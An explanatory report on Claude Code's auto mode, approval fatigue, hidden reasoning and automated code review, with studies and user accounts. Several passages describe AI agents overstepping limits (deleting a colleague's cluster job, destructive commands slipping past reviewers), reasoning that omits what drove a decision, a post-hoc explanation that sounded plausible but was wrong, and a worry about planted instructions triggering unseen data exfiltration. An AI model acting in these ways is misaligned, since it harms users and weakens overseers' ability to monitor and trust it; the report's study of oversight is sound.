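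### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026, according to its *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). Customers on the Team plan got it first. Anthropic extended it to the individual Pro plan in the week of 18 May, the same week as the London conference. When the bank developer asked for more controls, Claude Code still requested approval by default, and anyone using auto mode had chosen it.

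That changed on 14 August for the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already picked another default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. Enterprise customers, and firms using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month, but it took longer. According to the September documentation, Enterprise sessions still started in manual mode, and on 22 October the company was still promising to email administrators before the change.

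The December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* no longer limits the auto mode default to certain plans. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. A bank's administrator can still keep staff in manual mode, but must now select that mode.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

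Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared each tester's answer with auto mode's decision on the same command.

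| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reported that auto mode alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. By subtraction, both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

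A cautious customer might want both checks, which together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. Adding the tester to auto mode raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and somebody has to answer every prompt. Adding auto mode to the tester raises the rate from 13.6% to 89.6%.

The person adds so little partly because the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands. At their average rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of those, but they refused 6. A customer such as a bank might well still want a better reviewer, since someone who caught half of the 116 would bring the combined rate to about 94.5%.

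Developers may do better on their own systems than the testers did on somebody else's. They know which folders matter and would be accountable for losing one, while the testers had none of their own data at risk and presumably wanted to finish the task. But developers would need to be more than six times as good as the testers to match auto mode. The testers' job was also easier in one respect, because every session contained a dangerous command. Such commands are much rarer in ordinary work, and people tend to miss things they seldom see.

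A high catch rate is useful only if auto mode also lets harmless actions through, and it appears to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in a test for the March preview on 10,000 actions from employees' real work, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Most wrong refusals require Claude to make one more attempt. Anthropic also had outside specialists attack auto mode and strengthened it in response, but the company does not claim that the classifier stops every harmful action.

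The experiment's bigger gap, at least for a bank, is that it tested only clearly dangerous commands. An agent can also do harm through an ordinary edit, such as removing a check for duplicate payments. Manual mode would ask the developer to approve that edit. Auto mode lets Claude make most edits to project files without consulting the classifier, since a reviewer can see them later and version control can undo them. A customer who moves to auto mode therefore gets much better protection against destructive commands but loses one chance to notice a bad edit while the work is under way. Judging by the testers' performance, developers may not have been very likely to notice it anyway.

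### Tired reviewers and unclear prompts

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure, because even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands.

Developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, most of whom used Claude Code, for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They also ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

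Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This gives some reason to hope that developers would notice a dangerous command among routine ones. But people probably overstate their own care, and most of the testers approved a command chosen for being obviously dangerous.

Another problem is that a prompt shows a command but not its effects, which the user has to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports concerning agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the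 script contains.

Even a readable command can be hard to judge. In one incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt would have shown a normal cancellation, and only someone who recognised the job's name could have seen that it might belong to a colleague.

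People do much better when the prompts are few and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Most of them allowed one that few would call harmful, a phone call to confirm a flight. They blocked about 68% of the other six.

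That is a far better result than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise, saw plain descriptions of each action and finished in about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested. A developer also has code to write and may go days without seeing a dangerous command.

Yan's study also complicates the claim that fewer prompts make people more careful. For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the people who saw every prompt. The session may have been too short for anyone to get tired, so the result may not apply to a full working day. Still, a company that cuts prompts should not assume its staff will read the remaining ones properly.

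A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked the least. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Requiring an approval prompt for sensitive actions leaves the decision to a person but does not ensure that they decide well.

Users review plans more critically than permission prompts, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of prompts. In plan mode, Claude studies the code and writes a plan, but it cannot edit the source until the user agrees. The user can approve the plan, edit it in a text editor or tell Claude to keep planning.

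The two figures measure different decisions. A user may reject a plan only because they want a small change, and little is lost because the work has not begun. Even so, a developer might well approve the command that removes a duplicate-payment check but object to a plan that proposed removing it. The developer can object at that stage only if Claude mentions the removal in the plan, and an agent on a long run may make many decisions that its plan never mentioned.

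### What happened in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

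Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These developers were working on real systems that they could damage, which answers one objection to the experiment. But auto mode was still optional in those months, so they chose their own mode. A developer about to work on a live database had good reason to stay in manual mode, as the cloud engineer at Gusto does. If many developers did the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the prompts worked well. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction if enthusiasts gave auto mode their most ambitious jobs.

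The percentages also don't show how often Anthropic's systems flagged each kind of session. Suppose they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Manual mode would then have 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per thousand and auto mode 0.72, so manual approval would look slightly safer. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed by that much, but without the actual rates a customer cannot work out the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

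Manual mode also often let commands run without approval. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules amounted to much the same thing. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside while it is on, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that manual-mode users no longer reviewed. A bank that stopped its staff from writing these rules might get better results from manual mode, though its developers would see more prompts and presumably tire of them sooner.

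### How experienced users supervise Claude

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt Claude more. Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

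Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action.

The interpretation is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to prevent harm. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. The study does not count how many interruptions prevented harm. People who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been bolder from the start than those who gave up early.

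The study came out a month before the auto mode preview, so the experienced users who let everything through had no classifier to replace their own approval. Many developers had stopped reading prompts before Anthropic offered them an alternative. A developer who still reads every prompt carefully has more reason to hesitate over auto mode, because it replaces their own review with the classifier's.

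Someone also has to be present to interrupt an agent. In the February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by January one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. A developer can check on work of that length while doing other things. Nobody can do so for agents that run overnight, as Nuro's do, and Cherny could hardly watch a few hundred at once. The habits Anthropic observed in February may therefore offer little protection for the work auto mode is meant to enable.

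Claude's own questions provide another check. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic described such stops as an important kind of oversight. However, according to the documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, though it still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. Overnight runs need this behaviour, but during the day it may cause developers to miss some of the few useful interruptions.

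### Formal approval at a bank

A bank's formal change approval has little in common with a permission prompt. Typically, a developer describes a finished change and the reason for it, a colleague reads it, and a named person decides whether it may go into use. The approver might see a few changes a day instead of hundreds of commands, and can spend an hour on one.

Anthropic did not test auto mode against this process. Its tests support the comparison Wu made to Willison between auto mode and an average human reviewer, if that reviewer is someone clicking through prompts. They do not show that the classifier would outperform a specialist who has time to read and authority to refuse.

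Anthropic accepts the distinction. When it introduced the preview, it said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. The classifier has improved since then, but Anthropic still advises reviewing high-stakes production changes personally. The bank developer could quote that advice to argue for keeping a person involved, but only for the riskiest changes.

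Formal review can deteriorate too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in public code projects over seven months of 2025. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The pull requests stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the period.

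The reviewers may have been right to relax, since the agents could have been getting better and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Claude Code also accounted for less than 2% of the reviews. But the reviewers commented less as their approvals rose, much like the testers late in a session. This weakens the case for dropping permission prompts on the grounds that people will check the finished work, because they may check less carefully after seeing many good pull requests.

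Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone take a second look after a long run of approvals. A bank could do both, while leaving routine commands to the classifier and having its staff review only plans and anything that reaches production. It could also repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff by occasionally adding a deliberately faulty change to the review queue and withdrawing it before release. The share its reviewers caught would be more useful to the bank than either 13.6% or 89%.

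## What Claude Code stopped showing, and whether seeing it would help

A developer who has stopped approving each action can still watch Claude work and step in, if the screen shows enough to judge the work. In early 2026 Anthropic reduced what Claude Code displayed by default, first replacing the names of the files Claude was reading with a count, then hiding Claude's reasoning. Users can restore the file names and a summary of the reasoning, which is worth doing if they want to catch mistakes early. This would help a bank's auditor much less, because the reasoning may omit what actually led to a decision.

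### Actions, reasoning and summaries

An action is something Claude does with a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. Its written reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, is the text it produces before it acts or answers. A thinking summary is a shortened version of that text. If Claude is looking for a bug in a refund page, its actions might be reading four files and running one test. Its reasoning might run to several pages and include two explanations it considered and rejected, while the summary might mention only the explanation it settled on.

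| | 2025 | London event, May 2026 | Late 2026 | How to see it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Shown, with file names | Shortened, with the current file named while Claude worked | Shortened, for example to a command and a line count | Press Ctrl+O, or set `verbose` to true |
| Thinking summary | Visible in verbose mode, perhaps also by default | Hidden | Hidden | Set `showThinkingSummaries` to true, then press Ctrl+O |
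| Full reasoning | Unclear | Hidden | Hidden | No setting shows it |

The 2025 entries for reasoning are the least certain. *Verbose mode* (2026), a user's guide dated 10 January, describes Claude Code as showing short progress summaries by default and all of Claude's thinking when the user turned on verbose output. It does not make clear whether that thinking was the model's original text or a longer summary.

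The default in May is clearer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* six days before the London event, developers working interactively saw only a collapsed stub in place of the thinking by default. Scripts and other programs that ran Claude Code always received the summaries. A developer therefore saw less of the reasoning by default than a script that might be running unwatched. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists the same interactive default in late November.

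Users have to turn the summaries on before they need them. With the default setting, Anthropic's servers remove the thinking before sending the response, so the saved record of a session does not contain it. In *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, the blogger 0o_MrPatrick_o0 describes opening such a record and finding an encrypted signature of 600 characters but no text. The blogger also reports that customers can get the full reasoning only through an enterprise agreement. The developer in London who noticed the missing reasoning could therefore have turned on summaries, but presumably only for later work.

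Anthropic has also added to the display. In auto mode, when Claude Code directs the model to edit files through shell commands, it now lists the files that changed during each command and shows the differences. The list can include a file that another program changed at the same time, but it is still useful for anyone who no longer approves commands.

### The dispute over file names

Version 2.1.20 replaced the names of the files Claude was reading with lines such as "Read 3 files". Users complained on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports, and on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where Cherny replied under the username bcherny.

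Cherny argued that Claude Code had come to produce too much output for a terminal window to display well. When the tool first appeared, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By early 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes days, and every action added lines to a window that has one font size and may redraw slowly. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display for more than a month before its release. Cherny said most users preferred it, but he accepted that it had "missed the mark" for some.

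Some of the objectors had a specific use for the file names. Btown, a chief technology officer, said that in a large company's code the word "payment" may appear in files from different parts of the business, so Claude can easily start in the wrong place. Btown wanted to check the file names for the first few seconds and then move on to another task. A count doesn't show whether Claude is reading the right files. Another commenter asked Cherny what anyone was supposed to do with the number. He replied that Anthropic was looking for a balance, and that it might hide more as models improved, but not yet.

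Cherny responded by changing verbose mode, which had shown everything, including Claude's thinking. It would now show file paths, and users would press Ctrl+O for the rest. This gave btown roughly what they wanted, but the name "verbose" was now misleading, and people who had relied on the mode to show everything lost that view. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed the mode. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.1.45 of 17 February then restored part of the old default by showing the current file or search term under the summary line while Claude worked. On 20 March, another update shortened the display of searches of connected outside services to a single line that names only the service.

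The users had the stronger argument, at least for short tasks. A file name takes up one line and is a fact about what the agent did. Cherny's point is stronger for longer runs, since nobody will read four hundred file names, but even then a developer may want to see the first five.

### AMD's complaint about hidden reasoning

The setting that hid the reasoning has the date 12 February 2026 in its name, but it seems to have reached most users in early March. A commenter in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, a June Hacker News discussion, remembered 2.1.68 as the last version to show thinking in the normal display, and version 2.1.71 came out on 7 March.

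Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at AMD, then published on GitHub an analysis of her team's Claude Code sessions. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Laurenzo thought Claude Code had been getting worse since about February and found a strong correlation between hidden reasoning and poorer work on complex tasks. Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget* reports that the analysis covered 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool uses and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, and that the share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% to 100% in about a week.

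Over the same period, Claude went from studying the code before changing it to editing first. Laurenzo's team also had an automatic check that detected when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. It was never triggered before early March, and was triggered about ten times a day afterwards. Laurenzo argued that advanced engineering work requires long reasoning, and said the team's senior engineers had all noticed the decline.

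Cherny replied on GitHub and Hacker News that the setting affected only the display and that the model reasoned as much as before. Saved sessions no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone who analysed them might think the model had not reasoned when its reasoning was only hidden. He pointed instead to two changes that did affect how much the model reasoned. From 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, the model determined how long to think, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level, which governs how much the model reasons, from high to medium.

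The dates mostly support Cherny about the display. According to Laurenzo's analysis, as Cherny quoted it, reasoning depth had fallen about 67% by late February. If most users could still see the reasoning then, hiding it cannot have caused that fall. The lower effort level cannot have caused it either, because that change came in March. Of the changes under discussion, only adaptive thinking came early enough to have caused it.

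The cause of the later decline is harder to identify. The lower effort level and the hidden reasoning reached users at almost the same time, so a decline that correlated with one would also correlate with the other. The work may well have got worse, as Laurenzo said, without the hidden reasoning being part of the cause.

Cherny noted that Anthropic had announced the new effort level in a dialog box and that users could change it back. But one user replied that they had learned of the change only after the quality "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day's work.

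### What Anthropic conceded in April

On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes. Anthropic had by then reversed or fixed all three.

| Change | In force | What Anthropic conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort level | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent, and this was "the wrong tradeoff" for a faster response |
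| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | It hurt coding quality, and one test showed a 3% drop |

This largely vindicated users who had said the product was worse. Anthropic did not concede that hiding the reasoning had made it worse, and adaptive thinking is not among the three changes. The earliest of them dates from 4 March, so they don't explain the February part of Laurenzo's complaint. One Hacker News commenter took something bcherny had written separately as admitting a bug in which adaptive thinking gave some tasks too little reasoning, and asked why he had not said so in reply to Laurenzo.

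The bug of 26 March is good evidence for Laurenzo's broader claim that reasoning matters. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to why it made an edit. The bug removed that reasoning, and Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The reasoning was clearly useful to the model, but that does not establish that it would be useful to a person or that it accurately describes how the model reached its decisions.

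The same bug also complicates the claim that display settings affect only the display. Anthropic's testers missed the bug partly because a separate change in how Claude Code displayed thinking had suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic did not say whether this was the change Laurenzo had complained about, and in this case the change apparently improved sessions. Still, a customer that tests each update has reason to include those described as cosmetic.

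The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews as well as Anthropic's tests, and finding the cause of the bug took more than a week. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain what had happened, while users assumed the fault was theirs. "Silence" is a fair description of Anthropic's handling of the bug, which users could not have known about, but it is too strong for the change in effort level, which Anthropic had announced and had already reversed on 7 April. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test changes to Claude's instructions more widely and to introduce risky changes gradually.

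### Why hide the reasoning

Cherny said Claude Code left out the summaries by default because most people did not look at the thinking and responses were faster without them. Both reasons are believable. A developer with ten sessions open is unlikely to read every summary, and another program has to write each one while the developer waits.

Many users suspect a commercial motive. A rival could train its own model on Claude's reasoning, a technique known as distillation, to copy some of Claude's ability cheaply. In the June discussion, a commenter quoted a line from Anthropic's documentation, according to which summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". Misuse could easily include distillation, and Anthropic has written elsewhere about preventing distillation attacks. But the quoted line does not mention rivals, so distillation is the users' interpretation.

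Speed explains why Anthropic hides the summaries by default, but not why it withholds the full reasoning, because showing the original text would not require a summary. One user made this point to Cherny by asking to see the actual thinking without the delay. Concern about distillation explains why Anthropic would withhold the full text, but it does not explain well why Anthropic hides summaries that any user can restore with one setting.

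A customer who dislikes the default can therefore change it in a minute, but getting the full text will require negotiating with Anthropic, which probably considers that text valuable.

Some users consider it a security risk to withhold Claude's full reasoning. One commenter in the June discussion worried that an attacker could plant instructions that affected the reasoning but never appeared in the summary, and that Claude might then send data out while the user read a harmless summary. A good record of Claude's actions would be a better defence than the full reasoning, because it would show that data had been sent regardless of what Claude wrote.

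### Whether the reasoning is accurate

A model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer, then checked whether models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%, according to a passage quoted in the replies to bcherny. In most cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had influenced the answer.

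In another 2025 Anthropic result, quoted in the June discussion, the model's text suggested that it had used a calculator, but what researchers saw of its internal workings suggested that it was guessing.

The 25% measures how often the text mentioned one particular influence. The rest of the text could have been sensible, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of the reasoning was false. The test also used questions with planted hints, which is a different task from fixing a bug over several hours.

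The figure also should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models may mention more of what influences them, or less. Their reasoning may also be hard to follow. In June, one commenter pointed to a section on "illegible reasoning" in Anthropic's report on its Fable and Mythos models. Displaying reasoning that people cannot follow would not help, even if it were accurate.

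A user who turns on thinking summaries today reads a shortened version of Claude's written reasoning, which may itself be incomplete. If the reasoning mentions a hint once in three pages, a two-sentence summary might well omit it. A summary can also make the work look tidier than it was, because false starts are likely to be cut.

### What users caught by reading it

Many developers nevertheless found the reasoning useful. One told Cherny that they stopped Claude when they saw it reasoning in the wrong direction, and that after a failure they used the text to work out what to change before trying again. Another often realised while reading it that they had left something out of their instructions. A third sometimes saw Claude decide that it needed to look at several things and then not look at them. With the reasoning hidden, that user could no longer notice this and tell Claude to go back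 and look.

One user ran a small program that monitored the reasoning of several unsupervised agents and interrupted them when certain words appeared, such as "pragmatic", which in that user's experience meant Claude was about to settle for a poor fix. This is crude, and another commenter pointed out that a pragmatic fix can also be a correct one. But it can cover more jobs than a person could watch, and it works even if the text doesn't fully explain what Claude is doing, as long as the text gives useful warning.

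The most detailed case comes from a commenter in the June discussion. Opus 4.8 had put a new feature into a separate and needlessly complicated module. When the developers asked why, it said this would let the company deploy and test the feature separately. After many more questions, they found that a line recently added to the project's standing instructions had led Claude to treat the original module as old code it must not extend. The commenter believed the developers would have seen this immediately if Claude Code had shown its reasoning.

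That seems likely but not certain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention a hint it had used. The case is more convincing as a warning about asking Claude to explain itself afterwards. Its first answer sounded reasonable but was wrong, while reasoning written before the decision might have contained the real cause.

Other users found Claude's reasoning less helpful. One had often seen Claude write confused, irrelevant reasoning and then do the right thing anyway, so interrupting it would have stopped good work. Another had never found the full reasoning very useful and preferred a summary. A third thought the code would always be a better guide to what Claude was doing than its reasoning.

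All of this is anecdotal, and people who miss a feature are more likely to write about it than people who never looked at it. If Cherny is right that most users ignored the thinking, they lost nothing when it was removed. But the complaints show that an attentive minority used it to correct Claude. Users in Anthropic's February study also often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing context. Seeing which files Claude has opened and what it is assuming would help them do this.

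### For debugging

Reasoning that is only sometimes informative can still help a developer find a mistake. If the summary shows that Claude is treating a module as obsolete, the developer can check the module and correct the assumption in a minute. An uninformative summary takes little time to read, and the developer can still read the code and run the tests. The summaries are worth the time as long as they reveal enough of the causes.

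Developers have good reason to turn on file names and thinking summaries for unfamiliar or complicated code, especially in the first few minutes, when a wrong assumption is easiest to correct. On routine jobs they can reasonably leave both off. On overnight runs nobody is there to interrupt, so the text is useful mainly the next morning, and only if someone turned on the summaries before the run began.

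Anthropic has since added a feature, "You should know", that may suit people who will not read the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a second agent rereads the conversation from time to time during longer tasks. It looks for one thing the user might have missed, such as a trade-off Claude did not mention, and puts a short note about it above the input box. The user can ask for an explanation, pass the note to Claude or dismiss it.

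This is closer to what most developers need than several pages of thinking. If Claude dropped a check for duplicate payments to save twenty minutes, a note about that decision would be far more useful than a full account of the run. But the feature is off by default and adds to the cost of a session. The second agent uses the same model as the first, so it may share the first agent's misunderstandings. It also cannot open files or run commands, so it cannot check whether a suspected problem is real.

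### For audit

An auditor has a harder question, because the answer may depend on what the text does not mention. Suppose a bank forbids its agents to use one customer's data when making decisions about another, and the auditor suspects that there is a 20% chance an agent did so. The reasoning mentions no such data. If the model would have mentioned it 25% of the time, and never mentions data it did not use, the chance that it broke the rule is still

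0.20 × 0.75 ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%.

Reading the whole file has barely changed the auditor's mind. If the model mentioned such things 90% of the time, finding no mention would reduce the chance to about 2%, and the reasoning would be valuable evidence. The 16% is only an illustration, because the rate used to calculate it comes from a model that has since been replaced, in a different kind of test. A bank that wanted to rely on reasoning text would have to measure the rate for the model it uses, and measure it again whenever the model changed.

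Reasoning that does mention the forbidden data is much more useful, because it gives the auditor something to investigate. A bank might keep thinking summaries as leads but use the record of files read, commands run and changes made as its main evidence, since that record can show whether the agent opened the other customer's file.

Even complete and accurate reasoning would explain only why the agent acted, and not which person had allowed it to make the decision.

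## Whether developers still understand the code they ship

MIT Technology Review reported that at the London event in May, almost half the audience raised their hands to say they had shipped a pull request in the past week that was written entirely by Claude. Most of them had not read the code.

The room was full of Claude users, so it is unclear how common this is elsewhere, and some of the unread changes may have been trivial. But the case for dropping permission prompts depends on someone reviewing the finished pull request, and many of these developers had skipped that too.

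Katelyn Lesse, an engineering leader at Anthropic, thought teams had lost sight of established engineering practice. Yet Anthropic's own Claude Code team was already letting some changes through without a human reviewer. This is consistent with her view if the team built other safeguards before it stopped reading those changes, but a developer in a hurry has probably not done that.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes code review as a way both to find faults before release and to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Automation can find faults without spreading that knowledge, so a company could ship good code that its own staff understand poorly.

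### How Anthropic replaced human reviewers

Human review at Anthropic was often thin before automation. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published when Anthropic released its Code Review tool as a preview in March 2026, reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that only 16% of pull requests had been getting substantive review comments. With the tool, 54% did. The 16% is a low baseline, but it does not prove that people ignored the other pull requests, since a good change may need no comment.

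Wu and Shihipar described the stages to Willison. At first people reviewed everything, as code owners still do for the most critical parts. The team then ran Claude's automated review on every pull request and compared its findings with human reviewers' findings, file by file. The team stopped requiring a person to read changes to files where the automated review was catching every issue. After an incident, engineers added the pull request that had caused it to a set of tests, so that they would notice if a later version of the reviewer started missing that kind of fault.

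This is a careful way to proceed, but "every issue" can only mean every issue that somebody found. If Claude and the human reviewer both overlooked a fault, the comparison would have counted it as a success for both. Once people stop reading a file, the team has nothing to compare Claude's review with unless someone still reads a sample, so it learns of Claude's misses mainly when something breaks.

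By October the process had more steps. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the earlier conversation. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, describes how a classifier then decides how many people must approve the change.

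| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind an on/off switch | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as the auto-updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a pull request for human review even when the table does not require it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, and Wang adds that this person can be the author. If the author is the only person involved and has not read the code, as in the show of hands, it merges without any human having read it.

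Anthropic's reason is the volume of changes, which in its main shared repository (separate from Claude Code's) rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. No plausible number of reviewers could read them all line by line. In November the company offered customers a step in the same direction with Claude Ship, which, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), can approve changes that a team's policy permits.

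### Fifty rounds of review

One change to an internal command-line tool went through more than fifty rounds of review and correction overnight. The team traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of it had been there at the first review, so the reviewer was mostly finding old mistakes a few at a time. In June, Cherny had told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's team of Claude reviewers caught "pretty much every bug". Perhaps they do eventually, but a single review can evidently miss a good deal.

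The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. @IT reports that the share of Anthropic's internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78% as a result, and the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Both figures could also improve if the reviewer became less thorough, so it matters that the team also tracks how many known bugs it catches. The team runs the reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or had to be undone.

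The team also says it lacks a circuit breaker, which would automatically require more human approval if incidents or reversed changes became more frequent. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. For now, someone has to notice the increase on a dashboard and tighten the rules by hand. That may be fast enough for a team that watches its figures closely, but a customer could easily copy the automated approvals without the monitoring.

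The blogger paddo is worried because all the reviewers are Claude (*Claude Reviewing Claude*, 2026). If Claude has a blind spot, several Claudes voting on a finding will tend to share it. Suppose each reviewer misses one bug in five. If their misses were independent, three reviewers would all miss a given bug less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they always missed the same bugs, they would miss 20% of bugs no matter how many reviewers voted.

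paddo has a rough measure of the problem. In five weeks of his logs, a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude 51 times, and in 29 of those reviews it found a serious bug. One was a refund that the software counted twice after a payment service timed out, which is the sort of fault a bank would want someone to catch. The figures exaggerate Claude's misses, as paddo says himself. A single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, some bugs arrived in commits made between the two reviews, and Claude was reviewing at medium effort. It was also Claude that judged which of the findings were real, and it threw out about a quarter of them. Even so, a second model costs little to add, and the argument for one does not depend on the exact rate.

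### What happened to quality

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is a good result, but the number of reversed changes may not have fallen. If the total exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more of them (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The number matters because users notice how many faults reach them.

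The best independent evidence comes from a company that sells customer-support software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month, mostly with Claude Code. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

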